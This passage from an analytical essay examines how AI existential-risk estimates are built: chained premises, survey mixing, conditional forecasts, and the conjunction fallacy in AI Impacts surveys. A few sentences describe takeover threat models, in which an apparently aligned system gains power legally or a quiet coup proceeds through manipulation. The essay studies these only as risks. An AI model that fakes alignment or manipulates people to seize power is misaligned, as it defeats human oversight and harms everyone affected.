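The random mixing is a more serious problem. Suppose one respondent gives all six steps 10% and another gives them all 90%. Their products are 0.0001% and 53%, which average 27%. If a computer instead picks each step's estimate at random from one of the two, the average product is only 1.6%. Most of the simulated chains combine estimates from both respondents and so represent a view that neither holds.

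Random draws repeat the conditioning error in another form, because they give both people equal weight at every step, however often one of them has been right. The essay includes a warning that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In the survey, the mixing nearly halved the average, from 17.3% to 9.6%. Bates regarded this as tolerable when opinions about AI risk differ by factors of ten or more. But the drop is larger than the gap between the product and the direct answer, even though the calculation was meant to correct people's intuitions.

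Bates also merged two pairs of steps, leaving four, to check whether the number of steps was driving the result. The geometric mean barely changed, but merging could hardly have changed it, because it meant multiplying each respondent's existing answers, and the geometric mean of a product is the same however the factors are grouped. To test the effect of the number of steps, Bates would have had to ask people to judge the merged steps directly.

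The critic also objected to the survey itself. Someone who has spent weeks on a chain may learn to condition each step on the earlier ones, but many people filling in a form will stay near 50% or judge each step on its own, even when told not to. With random mixing, a few answers that are too low lower the results of a large share of the simulated chains. The critic expected the same survey to give a much higher risk if it listed alternative ways to fail instead, but thought this would be just as bad because it would probably be an overestimate.

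Bates accepted that the model's structure was a separate source of uncertainty, but didn't agree that a looser structure must raise the estimate. If it made deliberate misuse of AI easier, for example, more catastrophes might come from misuse and fewer from out-of-control systems. Bates looked for other models and found only Carlsmith's, along with ten reviews that put new numbers into it. When Bates raised the odds in those numbers by half and assumed that AGI would be invented, 35% to 40% of the simulated chains came out below 3%, fewer than with the survey answers.

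The shortage of other models may be misleading. The critic wondered whether people who see many routes to disaster are less inclined to list steps and multiply their probabilities. If so, published chains will underrepresent pessimists, and combining the chains more cleverly won't correct this.

### Models that mix the two kinds of estimate

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* also builds on Carlsmith's premises, putting them into an interactive program where readers can enter their own probabilities. It separates disagreement among experts from uncertainty about what will happen, which is useful when one expert gives a step a 15% probability and another gives it 80%.

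The model also gives some weight to an "outside view", or general reasons to distrust forecasts like this one. For example, financial markets don't seem to have reacted as if AI were about to transform the economy. Participants at a workshop on the model recommended giving the outside view as much weight as the chain. If that means taking a simple average, a chain estimate of 5% and an outside view of 1% would combine to 3%. The ratio of 3% to 5% would reflect only the weight chosen for the outside view, so a model of this kind can't be used to measure the gap between multiplied premises and an overall judgment.

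Workshop participants thought that one step in Carlsmith's chain, a trillion dollars of damage, was an unnatural stage in several of the takeovers they discussed. In one, people hand over power to a system that only appears to be aligned, and it gains its resources legally. In another, a quiet coup proceeds through manipulation and economic pressure. Either could happen without a visible disaster first, and Carlsmith's chain would then miss it.

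They also showed how much a forecaster has to imagine when judging the High-impact failures premise. Alignment can be hard while some developers still manage it, so the earlier premises are compatible with very different worlds. Aligned systems may already be helping with defence, a frightening accident may have led governments to act, or a misaligned system may appear too suddenly for anyone to respond. The estimate should average over all of these, weighted by their likelihood. A forecaster will estimate too high by picturing only the sudden system, or too low by picturing only the well-defended world. The participants thought that Carlsmith's structure leans towards optimism because it includes so many ways to avoid catastrophe, but they didn't want to replace it with one in which survival requires everything to go right.

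A Bayesian network can show how a single cause, such as reckless developers, affects several later steps. It is a diagram of causes and effects in which each event has a probability for every combination of its causes. *AI X-Risk Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants* works through a network for misaligned AI to illustrate the method. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* (TD_Pilditch, 2022) presents an amended version that concentrates on the risk from losing control of AGI if somebody builds it by 2070, and notes that the arrival of newer GPT models has probably raised several of the inputs. Numbers chosen to illustrate a method aren't anyone's considered judgment, so they are of little use for measuring the gap between multiplied premises and overall judgments.

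### Ord's one in ten

Toby Ord has broken his 10% estimate into two steps: a roughly 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century, and an 80% chance that it then gets through the transition still in charge of its future. Multiplying 50% by the remaining 20% gives 10%. Because he offered these steps as a way to explain the 10%, they can't be used to measure a gap between the multiplied premises and his overall judgment.

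The Future Fund's figures have the same structure. It gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2100, and if its 15% risk from AGI that arrives by 2070 also applies to AGI that arrives later, multiplying the two gives 9%. In a chain this short, the number of steps does little to lower the result. But the second number covers most of the reasoning, so a reader who disagrees with it can't tell whether the disagreement is about alignment, deployment or the response to accidents.

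### Rebuilding a total from two branches

Conditional forecasts allow another kind of check. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that an AI system will seek power in an alarming way by 2050, and puts the risk of extinction at 30% if this happens and 10% if it doesn't. Their overall risk must then be 20% of 30% plus 80% of 10%, or 14%. If they say 17% when asked directly, their estimates are inconsistent. An omitted route to extinction can't explain the difference, because the two cases cover every possible future.

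In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues collected forecasts of this type for the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts and three highly skilled forecasters about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. One was whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend more than $5 million to disable a power-seeking AI. The researchers wanted to find the most informative questions, not to test whether people's totals added up.

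The experts, all highly concerned about AI, gave extinction an average probability of 17%. A diagram in the report shows how this estimate changes with the answers to three of the questions. But the experts had answered different sets of questions, so McCaslin and colleagues calculated the branches by multiplying the 17% by the average factor by which people raised or lowered their estimates. Because the branches are based on the 17%, recombining them wouldn't independently check that figure.

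Averaging experts' answers can make them look inconsistent even when each expert is coherent. Suppose two experts both put extinction at 17%. The first gives the warning event a 10% chance and would multiply the risk by 5 if it happened. The second gives it a 90% chance and would multiply the risk by 1.1. To be coherent, the first must multiply the risk by 0.56 if the event doesn't happen, and the second by 0.1. Combining the average probability with the average factors gives a total of 29%, which is 1.7 times what either expert believes. Testing for a real inconsistency would require each expert's own total, their probability for the event, and their separate judgments of the risk with and without it.

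## Expert surveys in which the narrower question drew the higher answer

If a vivid story can raise a directly stated probability, some of the gaps between products and overall judgments may arise because the overall judgments are too high. Professional forecasters showed this effect in an experiment. AI researchers' survey answers seem to follow a similar pattern, but the pattern has several other possible explanations.

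### Poland, oil and a flood

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would completely suspend relations that year. Participants chose from nine answers ranging from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

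The geometric mean was 0.14% for the break in relations alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. The group asked about both events therefore gave a probability more than three times as high as the group asked only about the break. This is the conjunction fallacy in a comparison between groups, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

The effect was smaller for similar pairs of questions. Forecasters at the congress put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, but the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Students at the University of British Columbia gave a probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

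Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely a break would be after an invasion than to judge how likely both are. The first probability is higher, and people may start from it and not adjust down far enough. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 2% chance, and a break a 10% chance if there is an invasion. The chance of both is 0.2%, but someone who starts at 10% and adjusts by feel might stop at 1%. Multiplying the two estimates would prevent this error.

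In other experiments the same people judged both events. Of 147 students who estimated percentages of men in a health survey, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The students who did this contradicted themselves, which no individual forecaster in Istanbul did. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies, but asking these students for percentages wasn't enough to prevent the error. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* reviews the dispute.

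### The question about control

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about the risk of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause this, and others for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause it.

Human extinction caused by losing control of an AI system can't be more probable than human extinction caused by AI advances, because it is one way AI advances could cause extinction. The general question also covers other routes, such as a person using an obedient system to kill everyone.

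| Survey | Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI advances in general | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | Inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | AI advances in general | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023 | AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| December 2024 | AI advances in general | not given | 10% | 18.3% |
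| December 2024 | All three versions together | 1,489 | not given | 18.2% |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* drew 738 responses from researchers who had published at two major machine-learning conferences. Each extinction question went to a random subset of respondents, and nobody saw both. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts described the 10% median for the narrower question as "weirdly more" than the 5% median for the broader one.

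In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report the same reversal in a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers, conducted in October 2023. This survey added a third version of the question, which limited the general risk to the next 100 years.

The fourth survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results for the general question and for the three versions combined, but not for the control question alone. If about half the answers were again to the general question, the other two versions together averaged about 18.1%. The control version could have been higher and the 100-year version lower, or both could have been near 18%. The median for the general question had risen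 to 10%, so the control question would again have had the higher median only if its median had risen above 10%.

### Chance and round numbers

In 2022, AI Impacts offered two explanations for the reversal. The difference could be noise, because different random subsets of respondents answered the questions. Respondents may also have judged the narrower event by how representative it seemed of an AI catastrophe, as Tversky and Kahneman's theory predicts.

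Noise was a reasonable explanation for the 2022 difference alone. Given how widely the answers varied, two groups of that size would differ in their means by at least 4.8 points about 8% of the time even if the underlying averages for the two questions were equal. For the 3.2-point difference in the larger 2023 survey, the probability is below 1%. The differences were also in the same direction, and both probabilities assume equal averages, whereas a coherent group should have given the control question a lower one.

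Medians are also safer to compare here than they were for the superforecasters' six premises. If nobody gives the narrower event a higher probability than the broader one, the group's median for the narrower event can't be higher either. When large, randomly chosen groups each answer one of the questions and the narrower event gets the higher median, this suggests that at least some people would have contradicted themselves if they had answered both.

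Round numbers make the effect look larger than it is. Many people answer 5% or 10% and few answer 7%, so a small shift can double the median. In 2023, 51.4% of those who answered the control question gave at least 10%, compared with between 41.2% and 50% for the general question. A difference of roughly 1 to 10 percentage points in that share therefore doubled the median.

The means measure the size of the effect better. The control question's mean was 1.3 times the general question's in 2022 and 1.2 times in 2023. The bunching of answers at 5% and 10% can't explain the whole shift, because the higher answers moved too. In both years, the middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points for the control question and 19 for the general one.

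### Did the two groups judge the same kind of event?

Some researchers may have misunderstood the control question, which asked how likely it is that human inability to control AI will cause extinction. They may have assumed that humans can't control AI and estimated only what would happen next. Someone who gives a 50% chance to losing control, and a 30% chance to extinction if that happens, should answer 15% but would answer 30% on this reading. If a tenth of the respondents made this mistake and answered about 30 points too high, that would account for almost all of the difference in the 2023 means.

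Tversky and Kahneman reserve the word "fallacy" for errors that most people would admit to after an explanation, and they wouldn't count an answer to a misunderstood question. By that standard, the surveys can't show that AI researchers committed the conjunction fallacy, because that would require asking them what they meant. Either way, the answers to the control question would be too high as estimates of the event it describes.

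Neither question had a deadline, so a difference in deadlines doesn't explain the reversal. The 100-year version is also narrower than the general question because, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out, a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance over all time. Its mean answer was 14.4%, below the 16.2% for the general question, as logic requires. Narrower questions therefore drew higher answers when they named a cause, but not when they set a 100-year limit.

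Other changes in wording had larger effects. In 2023, almost all the respondents also imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" an average of 9%, little more than half of 16.2%, even though extinction and permanent disempowerment would presumably both count as extremely bad and assuming such powerful AI should raise the risk.

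The five outcomes may have reminded people to leave room for good futures, whereas the extinction question mentioned only a disaster. This seven-point difference is more than twice the one made by naming loss of control. AI Impacts asked every respondent about extinction-like outcomes in two ways, so the individual answers could show how many people gave the broader category the lower number. The comparison is slightly inexact because AI could cause extinction before machines can do every task.

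The researchers' timelines contain an even larger mismatch. Sandkühler and colleagues report a 50% chance that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they don't report the same chance that all occupations will be fully automatable until 2116. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation's tasks, so the second date should hardly be later than the first. In the 2024 survey, the dates were still 56 years apart. Since these researchers' answers depend so much on wording, a three-point difference between two extinction questions isn't surprising.

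### A risk that people had overlooked

The answer to the control question may also be the more accurate one. A researcher who reads only "future AI advances" might think of engineered viruses or autonomous weapons, consider them unlikely to kill everyone, and write 5%. Another who reads about loss of control might think of a danger the first missed and write 10%. If the 10% is right, the first researcher should have answered at least 10%.

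The Polish experiment can be read the same way. Someone imagining why the superpowers would suspend relations might not have thought of an invasion of Poland. If 0.47% was a fair estimate for both the invasion and the suspension, the estimate for a suspension from any cause was at most a third of what it should have been. Neither event happened in 1983, which fits both estimates equally well.

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that naming a cause or motive tends to raise the judged probability of an action if the cause explains the action, seems fairly likely in itself, and doesn't come to mind immediately. In one of their tests, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him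 talking to the police, 50% did. The students who saw the shorter version could have thought of the motive themselves, but many probably didn't.

If people had overlooked loss of control, the difference between the questions should shrink as the danger becomes better known. It fell from 4.8 points in 2022 to 3.2 in 2023, but the uncertainty in the 2022 figure is far too large for the drop to be strong evidence. The 2024 results also fit this explanation. The mean for the general question rose to 18.3%, closer to the control question's 19.4% in 2023. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave at least 10%, about the same share as for the control question alone in 2023. But researchers could also have become more worried for other reasons, which would have raised the answers to every version.

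Another of Tversky and Kahneman's observations suggests that broad answers can be too low. They thought that imagining scenarios makes an outcome seem more likely when it follows from a series of likely steps than when it is equally probable but could happen in many unlikely ways. A general question about AI catastrophe covers many routes. Someone who pictures one or two of them and finds them unlikely may overlook the combined probability of the rest.

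A third group could help decide between the explanations. Its members would get the general question with a reminder that the catastrophe could come from loss of control or from anything else. If they gave about 20% or more, the reminder would explain the reversal, and the original general answer would look too low. If they still gave about 16%, the control answer would look too high, either because of the story or because people had misread the question.

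### People who had read the whole argument

Unlike people answering a one-sentence question, Carlsmith's reviewers and Good Judgment's superforecasters had his report to read. It describes loss of control at length, so a failure to think of that possibility can't explain why the probabilities they gave multiply to a low number.

An attractive story could still have affected the experts. The scenarios in these experiments were persuasive because their details explained how one event might lead to the next. Learning the relevant logic may not be enough to protect people from this effect. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests, 88 students compared two sequences of die rolls, one of which was the other with an extra roll at the beginning. When they saw the arguments for each answer, 76% recognised the correct one, that the shorter sequence must be more probable. A similar argument was much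 less effective when the question was about Linda, the supposed feminist bank teller.

A reader who multiplies six separate answers never has to judge the whole story at once. Most of the reviewers and superforecasters apparently got their stated probabilities this way, so the experiment with Poland gives little reason to think those figures are too high. It gives more reason to doubt the few who stated a probability well above the product of their answers. Expert 9, for instance, may have started from the conditional probability of disempowerment and not lowered it, although a misreading would explain the 15% just as well.

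The size of the effect in the surveys also doesn't show how much to lower Kokotajlo's 65%. The control question raised the mean by a factor of 1.2 or 1.3, but that factor compares two direct judgments by people who had read a single sentence, whereas Kokotajlo gave his estimate after working through the premises.

The superforecasters who read Carlsmith's report gave a median estimate of 0.3% in 2022, far below the 5% that AI researchers gave the general question that year. This is weak evidence that reading a long scenario does not always greatly inflate the estimate, because the superforecasters were forecasting only to 2070, judged a narrower event and may have been more sceptical to begin with. A better experiment would randomly give half of a group the full report and the other half only a definition of the catastrophe, and ask everyone for an overall probability before they saw any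 premises.
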